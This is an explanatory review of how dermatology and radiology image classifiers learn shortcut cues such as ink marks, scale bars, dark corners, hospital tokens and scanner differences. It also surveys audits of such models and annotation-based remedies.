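# Correcting shortcut cues in dermatology and radiology models with expert annotations

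## Shortcut cues and the marks that can counter them

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a magnified photograph of a mole or a chest radiograph, and outputs a number expressing how likely a disease is. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate that number from the pixels in many arithmetic steps, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on images already labeled with a diagnosis.

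Such a network sometimes relies on something that merely accompanies the disease in the training images, such as a pen mark beside a mole or the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A *shortcut cue* is an image feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease and may not predict the label elsewhere. *Beyond Classification* (2026) still lists scanner artifacts, image borders and background textures among the features that medical models may exploit. One family of remedies adds *annotations*, which are marks or labels beyond the diagnosis that show where the disease is or which parts of the image the model should ignore.

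### What a yes-or-no label can teach

For each training image x, the network computes a score f(x), positive for disease and negative for its absence. A loss function then measures the error, given the score and the correct label y, which is +1 for disease and −1 otherwise. The usual choice is log-loss, log[1 + exp(−y·f(x))], which is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and grows as the score moves the wrong way. Each training step calculates how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This step is repeated thousands of times.

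In that formula, the label is only a plus or minus sign. Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning To Focus* that standard classification losses rarely carry information about where in an image the relevant features are. These losses also carry no information about why an image has its label. Any pattern of pixels that helps separate the two classes will lower the loss, whether it is a lesion's ragged border or a piece of tape.

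Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so when the shapes moved, it did no better than guessing. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all distinguished stars from moons in the training pictures, so the pictures did not show which rule the designers intended.

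A hypothetical archive contains photos of 100 malignant and 100 benign moles. A colored sticker lies beside 50 of the benign moles and none of the malignant ones. The only real sign of disease is an irregular border, which is visible in 80 of the malignant moles and 20 of the benign ones. Of those 20 benign moles, 10 have stickers.

A model that calls every mole malignant makes 100 errors. Using the sticker alone (sticker means benign, no sticker means malignant) reduces the errors to 50, and the average log-loss can fall from 0.69 to 0.48. Using the border alone leaves 40 errors. The best available rule calls a mole malignant only if its border is irregular and it has no sticker. This leaves 30 errors, because the 10 stickered benign moles with irregular borders are now classified correctly. Using the sticker therefore improves the model by the only standard applied in training.

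Now suppose a clinic that puts a sticker on every patient adopts the model. The combined rule calls every mole benign and misses every cancer, while the border rule would have caught 80 in 100. The example's proportions have some basis in real data. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes colorful patches in about half the benign images and none of the malignant ones in the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC).

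A model may rely on a sticker even when the image also contains a reliable sign of disease. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this kind of failure with artificial data in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each example is a list of 300 numbers. One always equals the label, another agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and the other 298 are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was under 40%, worse than random guessing, on test data where the second number agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

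This happens because many settings of the weights separate the two classes perfectly, and gradient training on log-loss moves toward the one that does so with the smallest weights. Because the cue is large, a small weight on it produces a large score. The model then fits the hundred or so examples on which the cue is wrong by memorizing their noise, which is useless on new data. The result depends on the cue being much larger in magnitude than the true sign. A bright sticker next to a faintly irregular border seems to fit that condition, though this analogy was not tested in the experiment. Puli and colleagues also propose altered loss functions that reduce the problem without annotations, but their guarantee covers tasks in which the image fully determines the label, which may exclude moles that can only be diagnosed by biopsy.

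### Measuring performance and reliance

Most of the studies in this field report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It can be computed by comparing every sick patient with every healthy one, counting 1 for each pair in the right order and ½ for each tie, and dividing the total by the number of pairs. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* describes an equivalent method that explains the name. This method plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off, then adds up the area under the curve in narrow strips. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

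Suppose the sticker model scores moles by points. An irregular border adds two points, a sticker subtracts three, and the model classifies a mole as malignant if it scores one or more. This score has an AUC of 0.90 on the archive, compared with 0.80 for the border alone.

*Robust AUC* is AUC on only the test images in which the shortcut cue points to the wrong answer. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) compute it for collapsed lungs using only radiographs that show a collapse but no chest drain, or a drain but no collapse. For the moles, the equivalent images are malignant ones with a sticker and benign ones without. The point score ranks all of these malignant moles below all of the benign ones, so its robust AUC is 0, while a score based on the border alone would stay at 0.80. But the archive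 contains no malignant mole with a sticker, so someone would have to find such images elsewhere or make them.

An *attribution map* (or saliency map) shows how much each pixel contributed to the model's output. The simplest kind uses the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Other methods hide patches of the image and record the effect, or trace contributions through the network's layers. These methods can disagree. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) scored how strongly the maps of uncorrected skin lesion networks highlighted the region to be ignored, and got 33% with pixel derivatives and 64% with LIME, a patch-hiding method. Because a map is only an estimate of what the model used, a good score on images where the cue misleads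 is stronger evidence that the model ignores the cue than a map that doesn't highlight it.

### Three kinds of test

The sticker model looks excellent or useless depending on where its test images come from. Each row below has 100 malignant and 100 benign moles, and the border sign is as common as in the archive. The border rule alone would therefore classify 160 moles correctly, find 80 cancers and have an AUC of 0.80 in every row.

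| Test images | Correct, of 200 | Cancers found, of 100 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of the same archive | 170 | 80 | 0.90 |
| Correlation reversed: stickers on half the malignant moles, no benign ones | 120 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Another clinic, stickers on everyone | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Another clinic, no stickers | 160 | 80 | 0.80 |

In a random split, developers shuffle one archive and hold part of it back. Testing on the held-back images shows whether the model has merely memorized its training images, but it cannot expose a shortcut cue. Those images contain the cue in the same proportions as the training images, so relying on it raises the model's score. Developers often call the two parts independent, but Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) call this a misnomer in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, because both parts come from the same source.

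In a reversed split, a cue is associated with one diagnosis in the training images and with the other in the test images. Saab and colleagues use such a split for melanoma, reversing seven cues at once, including rulers, hair and ink markings. An AUC well below 0.5 on this kind of test is hard to explain unless the model relies on the cues. But the test covers only the cues its designers thought to include, and the size of the drop in performance depends on how severe they made the reversal, which may not resemble conditions in any real clinic.

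In an *external test*, researchers run the finished model unchanged on images from hospitals or clinics that supplied no training images. According to *RIDGE*, a set of criteria for assessing medical image models, an independently collected dataset often gives a better estimate of how a model will perform in new settings. But patients, equipment and habits all change at once, so a fall in the test score does not identify its cause. A steady test score does not rule out a shortcut either. At the clinic without stickers, the test cannot show that the model relies on them. At the clinic where every patient has a sticker, AUC also stays at 0.80, because subtracting three points from every patient's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but the model now misses every cancer at its usual cut-off.

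The cue can also accompany the disease. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained models on one American collection of chest radiographs and tested them on another, for which a radiologist had recorded the chest drains. With their largest training set, the external AUC for collapsed lung was 0.81 when all the positive images showed drains and 0.66 when none did. It was 0.74 with an even mixture, and the gap could not be seen from that figure alone.

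### Kinds of annotation and where they enter

A *distractor mark* shows a region the model should ignore, such as the sticker. A *disease mark* shows where the disease is, using a box or an outline. A computer can store either one as a *mask*, a grid with a one or a zero for each pixel. Saab and colleagues rank disease marks by how much information they give about location. A yes-or-no label ranks last because it amounts to a box around the entire picture, including the sticker. A box around the mole is tighter but may still include the sticker. An outline excludes everything around the mole.

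The remaining kind of annotation is the name of a clinical feature in the image, with or without its location. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Medical Image Classification via Natural Language Concepts*, Yan, Wang and colleagues build classifiers on clinical concepts expressed in words. The named feature can also be a distractor, such as a chest tube. Saab and colleagues describe an earlier chest radiograph model with 127 classes of finding, including five for chest tubes. Its performance did not drop on images without tubes.

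Annotations can enter at several points, including the training loss. An *explanation penalty* is a term added to the loss that grows when the model's attribution disagrees with the mark (a later section gives the formulas). Rieger and colleagues penalize any importance that the network gives to the colored patches in ISIC images. They marked these distractors with a color-based rule, without a clinician. Disease marks can also guide attribution. *Localization-Guided Supervision for Robust Medical Image Classification by Vision Transformers* uses masks of the diseased object to steer the attribution map toward it.

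Developers can instead train the network to predict the annotation, either the outline or the list of named features, along with the diagnosis. Or they can use the disease mark to crop the image, blanking out everything outside the mark before the network receives the image. Cropping removes a sticker beside the mole but not hair lying across the mole, and every new patient's image then needs the same treatment.

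The last route is feedback on a trained model. Unlike the other routes, it uses marks that people make in response to what one particular model has done. Friedrich and colleagues describe a loop in which a program selects some images and shows a person the model's prediction with its attribution map, the person marks what is wrong, and the developers retrain the model. The retraining may use a penalty, a reward for attending to the right region, or altered copies of the images that break the link between cue and diagnosis.

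Friedrich and colleagues argue that people find it easier to know a wrong reason than the right one, partly because the irrelevant part of an image is usually much larger than the relevant part. They add that rewarding a model for using the right region does not ensure that it stops using the wrong one. Both points favor distractor marks, but annotators can make these only for cues that someone has noticed. A disease mark also excludes unnoticed cues, because an outline of a mole leaves out everything beside it, including stickers and rulers.

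Neither kind of mark helps much against cues that have no location. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) includes the image acquisition protocol and patients' demographic characteristics among the features that models wrongly rely on, and annotators can't outline either. When a cue does have a location, annotators can mark it as a distractor only after somebody finds it, usually by auditing a model that already seemed to work.

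## Audits of skin cancer classifiers: pen marks, rulers and dark corners

The most direct way to audit a skin cancer classifier for a suspected cue is to give it two pictures of the same lesion, one with the cue and one without. The patient and diagnosis are the same in both, so a systematic difference in scores is almost certainly due to the cue. Auditors don't need the training images or the model's weights, so they can test commercial products.

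### Pen marks on the same moles

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with a surgical pen containing gentian violet, a purple dye. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested how these marks affect a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The team photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas (the deadliest skin cancer) with and without ink, then cropped the inked pictures by hand to remove the marks. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported percentages.

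| Pictures | Benign moles called melanoma, of 107 | Melanomas found, of 23 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 17 | 22 | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 58 | 23 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 3 | 23 | 0.993 |

*Specificity*, the share of benign lesions that a model classifies as benign, fell from 84.1% to 45.8% when there was ink on the skin. *Sensitivity*, the share of cancers that it finds, rose from 95.7% to 100%, but this is hardly an improvement, because the ink raised melanoma scores and pushed dozens of harmless moles over the cut-off along with the one melanoma that the classifier had missed. The fall in specificity is far too large to be due to chance, but 23 melanomas are too few to say much about sensitivity.

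False alarms more than tripled, but AUC fell by less than 0.05. AUC did not reflect most of the harm because every lesion in the marked set had ink, as in the imaginary clinic where every patient had a sticker.

The classifier made 17 false alarms on the original unmarked pictures and only 3 on the cropped ones, so something besides ink in the wider pictures was probably misleading it too. The comparison doesn't show what it was, because cropping removes hair, surrounding skin and everything else near the mole at once. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, repeat the original study's warning that an experienced dermatologist has to do the cropping, or important information may be lost.

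Winkler and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacted to ink because pen marks may have been more common on the melanomas among its roughly 120,000 training images. Their attribution maps, made with pixel derivatives, linked the blue marks to the false alarms, but such maps cannot show how the reaction arose. Outsiders cannot check the training images because the images and the model are proprietary.

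Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei therefore built a substitute from 35,574 ISIC images. They found the pen marks with a color threshold and checked the results by hand, then removed images of inked benign lesions and duplicated those of inked melanomas until their own model showed a similar bias. Their experiment makes Winkler and colleagues' explanation more plausible, since a correlation in the training data is evidently enough to produce the effect. But they created that correlation deliberately, so the experiment gives little indication of how strong the correlation was in the commercial product's data.

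Whether ink is a shortcut cue also depends on which diagnoses the model has to separate. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept inked pictures in its dataset, arguing that ink was probably less of a problem there because every lesion was going to be cut out. It conceded that doctors might be more likely to outline thicker melanomas, which would again correlate ink with the diagnosis.

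### Scale bars and the ruler story

Many skin images include a scale bar, a printed ruler that shows the size of the lesion. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added bars from different manufacturers to pictures of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. This gave them six sets with bars and one without, 910 images in all. They ran these through Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier from the German company FotoFinder.

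Without a bar, the classifier wrongly flagged 13 benign moles and found 20 melanomas. Four of the six bars reduced its specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, causing 60 to 107 false alarms on 107 benign moles. With the worst bar, it flagged every benign mole and still missed at least one melanoma, since sensitivity never exceeded 95.7% with any bar.

Only two of the six scale bars significantly reduced the AUC, from 0.953 to 0.848 with one and 0.520 with the other. At least two others more than quadrupled the false alarms without significantly changing the AUC. Two bars did no significant harm on either measure. An annotator who marks "ruler" on a training image is therefore using one label for objects that affected this classifier very differently.

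According to Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, the scale-bar study compared rulers pasted in by software with real ones lying on the skin and found no statistically significant difference in their effect on classification.

These measurements are much firmer evidence than the ruler anecdote often repeated in articles on medical AI. In its popular form, a network trained to recognize skin cancer had really learned to recognize rulers. For example, Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* states that such a network "was discovered to actually be looking for the presence of a ruler".

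*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (2017), by Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford, describes a network trained on 129,450 clinical images and compared with 21 dermatologists. Co-author Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist, later told The Daily Beast that dermatologists tended to measure only the lesions that worried them, and that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the image. The interview doesn't include the number of images with rulers, the size of the effect, or any mention of a test with the rulers removed.

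Scholars usually cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) for the story. Three of its five authors had worked on the 2017 network, so they were in a position to know whether the story was true. But the paper is a short reply to two letters about the promise and pitfalls of such tools, and there is no mention of an experiment on rulers in its abstract.

Novoa's remark is credible and much more modest than the version in Physics World. It doesn't establish on its own that the network used rulers. Suppose that 60 of every 100 lesions photographed with a ruler are malignant, compared with 20 of every 100 photographed without one. A perfect classifier that ignored rulers would still call lesions malignant three times as often when a ruler was present, because doctors had measured malignant lesions more often. A correlation between cue and diagnosis in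 an archive makes a shortcut possible, but a further test is needed to establish whether the model took it.

### Dark corners

A dermoscope, the magnifying instrument dermatologists press against the skin, has a round lens, so pictures may have black corners or a broad black ring around the lesion, depending on the camera's zoom. Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021), in *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, added small, medium and large dark corners to pictures of 173 benign and 60 malignant lesions and tested Moleanalyzer-Pro on the edited pictures. Small and medium corners made little difference. Large corners reduced specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%, raising the number of false alarms from 6 to 21, while the AUC stayed at 0.96. They did much less harm than ink or the worst scale bars.

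In *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) found a far larger effect in a network they trained themselves. They sorted 10,250 public skin images by whether they had dark corners, trained the network only on images without them, and tested it on 4,124 images with them, half of which were melanomas. The network's AUC was 0.88 on held-back images without dark corners and 0.61 on images with them. Its specificity, the share of non-melanoma images it classified correctly, was 23% on the images with dark corners and only 1% on those where the corners were large.

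Those two groups of images could differ in many ways besides their corners, so the drop in AUC from 0.88 to 0.61 is weak evidence about the effect of the corners. Pewton and colleagues also made a better comparison, using software to paint over the black areas with the neighboring colors and then retesting the same images. For large corners, the better of two painting methods raised specificity from 1% to 50% and AUC from 0.58 to 0.68. For small corners, painting changed almost nothing. Large black areas evidently caused much of the failure, but an AUC of 0.68 is still far below 0.88. Other differences between the two groups probably account for some of the remaining gap, and flaws in the painting may too.

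This network had never seen a dark corner in training, so it can't have learned to associate dark corners with melanoma. Pewton and colleagues point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, and the network may have treated the black area as pigment. If so, the dark corner in this experiment was an unfamiliar object that resembled a real sign of disease, not a shortcut cue.

Classifiers may also react to pen marks without having seen any in training. Blue-gray is one of the colors that dermatologists count when they assess a mole, and a classifier might mistake purple ink for it. Paired images show that a classifier reacts to a mark, but not where the reaction came from. The source matters for correcting the model, because annotations that mark dark corners as distractors can teach a network to ignore them only if the training images contain dark corners.

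The balanced ISIC collection that Pewton and colleagues started from had equal numbers of each diagnosis, but melanomas with dark corners outnumbered other lesions with dark corners by 1,493. The final size of the test set implies counts of 2,062 and 569. A network trained on the whole collection could therefore have lowered its loss by treating dark corners as a sign of cancer.

Pewton and colleagues also tried a remedy that required no distractor marks: they drew artificial dark corners with soft edges on the training images. On the dark-cornered test set, specificity rose from 23% to 49%, sensitivity fell from 90% to 73%, and AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.66. They conclude that the network learned to ignore dark corners, but this seems too strong, because corner size still greatly affected its predictions. The retrained network found 85% of the melanomas on images with small corners but only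 39% on images with large ones. Before retraining, it had classified nearly all images with large corners as melanoma, and afterwards it classified most of them as not melanoma.

In an earlier experiment by two members of the group, which they summarize in the same paper, removing the dark corners moved the areas highlighted in attribution maps strongly toward the lesion, but accuracy stayed about the same. Judged by the maps alone, the correction would have seemed successful.

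### Testing a list of features

Paired pictures work well for things that an auditor can add or remove, but it is much harder to make a second picture that differs only in the mole's symmetry or the patient's age. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues instead test whether a model's output depends statistically on such features across thousands of ordinary images.

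Reimers and colleagues test whether a model uses a feature by comparing only images with the same diagnosis. A correlation between the feature and the model's output across all images proves little, because both may depend on the true diagnosis. In the ruler example, a perfect classifier gives all malignant lesions the same answer, with or without a ruler, so the correlation disappears among them. If the output still varies with the feature once the diagnosis is fixed, they conclude that the model uses the feature.

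The simplest of their three versions of the test subtracts the average for each diagnosis from the image's feature value, does the same with the model's output, and measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of remainders. The program then shuffles the values and repeats the calculation a thousand times to estimate what chance alone would produce. The result is significant if the real figure is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones. The other two versions can also detect nonlinear relationships. Reimers and colleagues counted a feature as used when at least two of the three versions were positive, because the three often disagreed.

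They applied this to 23 model outputs. These had limited variety, because 15 were variants of one published design and the other eight were the separate disease scores of a single ensemble (several networks whose outputs are averaged).

As a control, they first tested four features that should be irrelevant, such as the angle of the lesion in the picture and the handwritten digit that its outline most resembles. They count only two of the 92 combinations of feature and output as positive, though their table appears to contain a third. The two they count both involve an image's number in the ISIC archive. Since the archive numbers images from one source consecutively, these may be real signs that the ensemble reacted to an image's source.

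The features of real interest come from the ABCD rule, which dermatologists use to score a mole's asymmetry, border, colors and internal structures. All nine of the first design's melanoma outputs depended on asymmetry and border. None of its six outputs for seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth for which the rule was not designed, did. In the ensemble, six of eight outputs depended on border and none on asymmetry. Only 6 of the 23 outputs depended on color.

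The classifiers evidently respond to some of what dermatologists look for, but they also depend on features that Reimers and colleagues consider biases. Of the 23 classifiers, 20 depended on the patient's age, 14 on skin color, 4 on sex, and 22 on the colored patches that accompany benign moles in the ISIC archive. Of the 12 features tested, only the patches occupy a region of the image, so an attribution map could not have revealed the others.

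The reliability of these counts depends partly on how the study measured the features. No dermatologist scored asymmetry, border or color. Dermatologists score the border by dividing it into eight segments and counting those where the lesion ends abruptly. Reimers and colleagues instead used 4πA/P², where A is the lesion's area and P is its perimeter. This equals 1 for a circle and decreases as the outline becomes more ragged, but it doesn't measure whether the edge is sharp or blurred. Their program counted a color as present if a single pixel had it, so the finding that most models ignore color may reflect a crude measure. The program also read skin color from a small square in the top left corner of each picture, where the lighting and the camera also affect the result.

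A deeper problem is that features are correlated. Benign lesions on older people may look different from those on younger people. A model that responded only to a lesion's appearance would then score the two groups differently, even among lesions with the same diagnosis, and the test would flag it as using age. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats features as independent, although real ones overlap. Age is also a debatable example of a bias, since melanoma is more common in older people and a dermatologist would take that into account.

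The counts of positive results also don't show how much these dependences matter to patients. The tests on age, sex and skin color used 10,015 images, and in a set that large, a very slight dependence can be statistically significant. The pen-mark study covered only one product and one cue, but it measured the size of the effect, which was 41 additional false alarms among 107 harmless moles.

Both kinds of audit also require someone to suspect the cue beforehand. To find unsuspected cues, auditors can have a generative network alter a photograph step by step until the classifier changes its diagnosis, then ask dermatologists to describe how the altered version, called a counterfactual image, differs from the original. Dermatologists can report a change in the surrounding skin or the overall tint as readily as a change in the mole, whereas an attribution map only highlights locations. But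 the network may change several things at once, and the classifier could be responding to any of them.

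## Audits of radiology models: hospital tokens, scanners and chest drains

A dermatologist can photograph the same mole with and without ink, but doctors can't X-ray a patient again on another hospital's machine just to test a classifier. Most audits of radiology models therefore compare groups of images taken at different hospitals, on different scanners, or with and without a treatment device in view. The groups usually differ in several ways at once, so the auditors have to work out which difference the model responded to.

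### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that extracted Mount Sinai's labels from written reports also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

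A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined AUC can be higher than both because it also compares patients from different hospitals. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about one in five of the other images. Using only the hospital to rank the images, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

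Training on data from both hospitals barely improved performance within either one. Networks trained on data from a single hospital had AUCs of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. Nearly all of the apparent improvement to 0.931 therefore came from the network telling the hospitals apart.

On the Indiana images, the jointly trained network's AUC was 0.815, down from 0.931 but slightly higher than its AUC within either of its own hospitals. The drop occurred because the network could no longer use the patient's hospital as a cue, not because it was worse at recognizing pneumonia in a new place. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia.

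The networks trained on a single hospital's images, from either NIH or Mount Sinai, performed worse on images from the other. AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 when the NIH network was tested on Mount Sinai images, and from 0.802 to 0.717 when the Mount Sinai network was tested on NIH images. Neither network was significantly worse on the Indiana images, but with 39 cases a real drop could easily have gone undetected.

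Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue by changing how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on held-back images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
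| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The study's best evidence is that the score on familiar hospitals rose with the imbalance in pneumonia rates between them, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so Mount Sinai's sicker patients can't be the explanation. The Indiana scores suggest that relying on the hospital also made the networks worse at recognizing pneumonia. This is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap and the published tests compare each network's two scores, not the Indiana scores of different networks.

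A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can recognize the hospital from the pixels. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Attribution maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Token styles differ between hospitals.

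The token has since become the most familiar part of the study, but the evidence about it is indirect. The maps came from the network that identified hospitals, not the one that diagnosed pneumonia, and Zech and colleagues don't report covering the tokens and retesting the pneumonia network. The hospital network also didn't seem to need the token. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 squares each, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This count may be too high, since each square in the network's last layer also draws on pixels outside it. But if it is roughly right, an annotator who marked every token as a distractor would leave most of the information about the hospital in the image.

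Training at a single hospital would not remove the problem. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable radiographs came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

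### Hip fractures in matched patients

Some of the same researchers later studied a single hospital system, Mount Sinai, in more detail. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,557 hip radiographs, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had 19 other facts about each case, such as the patient's age, any recent fall, and which scanner took the image.

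Models given only the pixels predicted every one of these facts better than chance. They distinguished the two most common scanners with an AUC of 1.00 and predicted whether a doctor had ordered the image as a priority with an AUC of 0.79, about the same as their AUC for fracture itself (0.78). A model given no image, only facts about how the hospital had handled the case up to the time of the X-ray, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve its predictions.

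A scanner's influence can't be removed from a radiograph, so Badgeley and colleagues controlled for it by changing which test images they compared. They kept all 207 images with fractures and chose a similar number without. When they chose the images without fractures at random, the image model's AUC was 0.77. Matching patients by age and sex gave 0.76. Also matching them by body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered the AUC to 0.67, and adding the scanner, department and other hospital factors lowered it to 0.52, no better than chance.

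The model would have appeared sound if the test had matched only on age and sex. Public image collections often include only demographic data, so there is nothing else to match on. Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public radiology collections record neither scanner settings nor hospital processes, so outsiders can't run the full test on them.

The result is weaker evidence about what neural networks in general can learn. To train many models quickly, Badgeley and colleagues shrank each radiograph to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and kept ten numbers that summarized the largest differences between images. The scanner was the best single predictor of eight of those ten numbers. A thin fracture line may well have disappeared before the fracture model received its input. The model was also trained on only 572 images with fractures,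 and a program had inferred those labels from clinical notes.

A stronger hip fracture network, trained by William Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, passed the same kind of test, with an AUC of 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched comparison patients. The test was easier to pass because Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on in the Australian data. Gale's team had also used a form of annotation, labels for the location of the hip joint, to train a network that cropped each radiograph to the joint before diagnosis. Cropping may have removed cues at the edge of the image. But the Adelaide network also worked at much higher resolution, with twice as many training images and a fracture rate of 12%, so the comparison can't show how much the cropping contributed.

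A model that relies on a patient's circumstances can cause harm even when those circumstances do predict fractures. A doctor who knows that the patient has fallen, and then reads a high score that partly reflects the fall, counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The difference was small but statistically significant, and the simulation did not involve real doctors.

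### COVID-19 and collections that don't overlap

Mount Sinai and NIH each supplied images of patients with and without pneumonia. In early 2020, researchers training COVID-19 classifiers often had no collection that included both classes, so they took images with COVID-19 from one collection and images without it from another. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore separated the two classes perfectly.

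DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this arrangement to audit it. Their positives were 408 radiographs that other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negatives were the 112,120 in the NIH collection. Their second dataset looked safer, with 1,596 positives and 96,270 negatives from the same region of Spain, but the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, over different periods.

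Networks trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on held-back images from the same dataset. On the other dataset, AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, a loss of 47% and 60% of the margin above chance, respectively. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) announced that the models' accuracy had been "reduced by half", which is only true of this margin.

A drop like this could have other causes. Journal figures, for example, probably show more obvious disease than hospital records, where a laboratory test may be positive while the lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted the Spanish images as positive only when a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and it also remained with simpler networks. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports a similar pattern in three published COVID-19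 models, which had AUCs above 0.93 on the public test set but performed clearly worse on images from elsewhere.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cues with attribution maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows, image edges and diaphragm. They then trained generative networks to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is consistent with real disease, but also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that the altered images usually fooled the classifiers. The alterations therefore included features the classifiers used, but this result doesn't show which ones mattered.

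The auditors edited some radiographs by hand, one feature at a time. In their published example, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The classifier's estimated chance of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. The swap had a much larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. The estimate for the positive image fell, but only to about 99%, so the marker alone evidently didn't decide the diagnosis.

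In another example, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive images. This multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, though the predicted probability stayed below 1%. An annotator could easily mark the text as a distractor, but it is much less obvious what to mark when the cue is the patient's position in the frame.

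These models likely harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one of the models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it was unclear whether anyone used it for patient care.

### A shortcut that two hospitals share

DeGrave and colleagues also concluded from their external tests that a model relying on a hospital habit that correlates with the disease will do well at any other hospital that shares the habit. Suppose two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, where the shoulders sit higher in the picture. A classifier trained at one that looks only at the shoulders will pass an external test at the other, but fail at a third hospital where everyone stands up. A high score at the second hospital may therefore reflect the shared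 cue rather than anything in the lungs.

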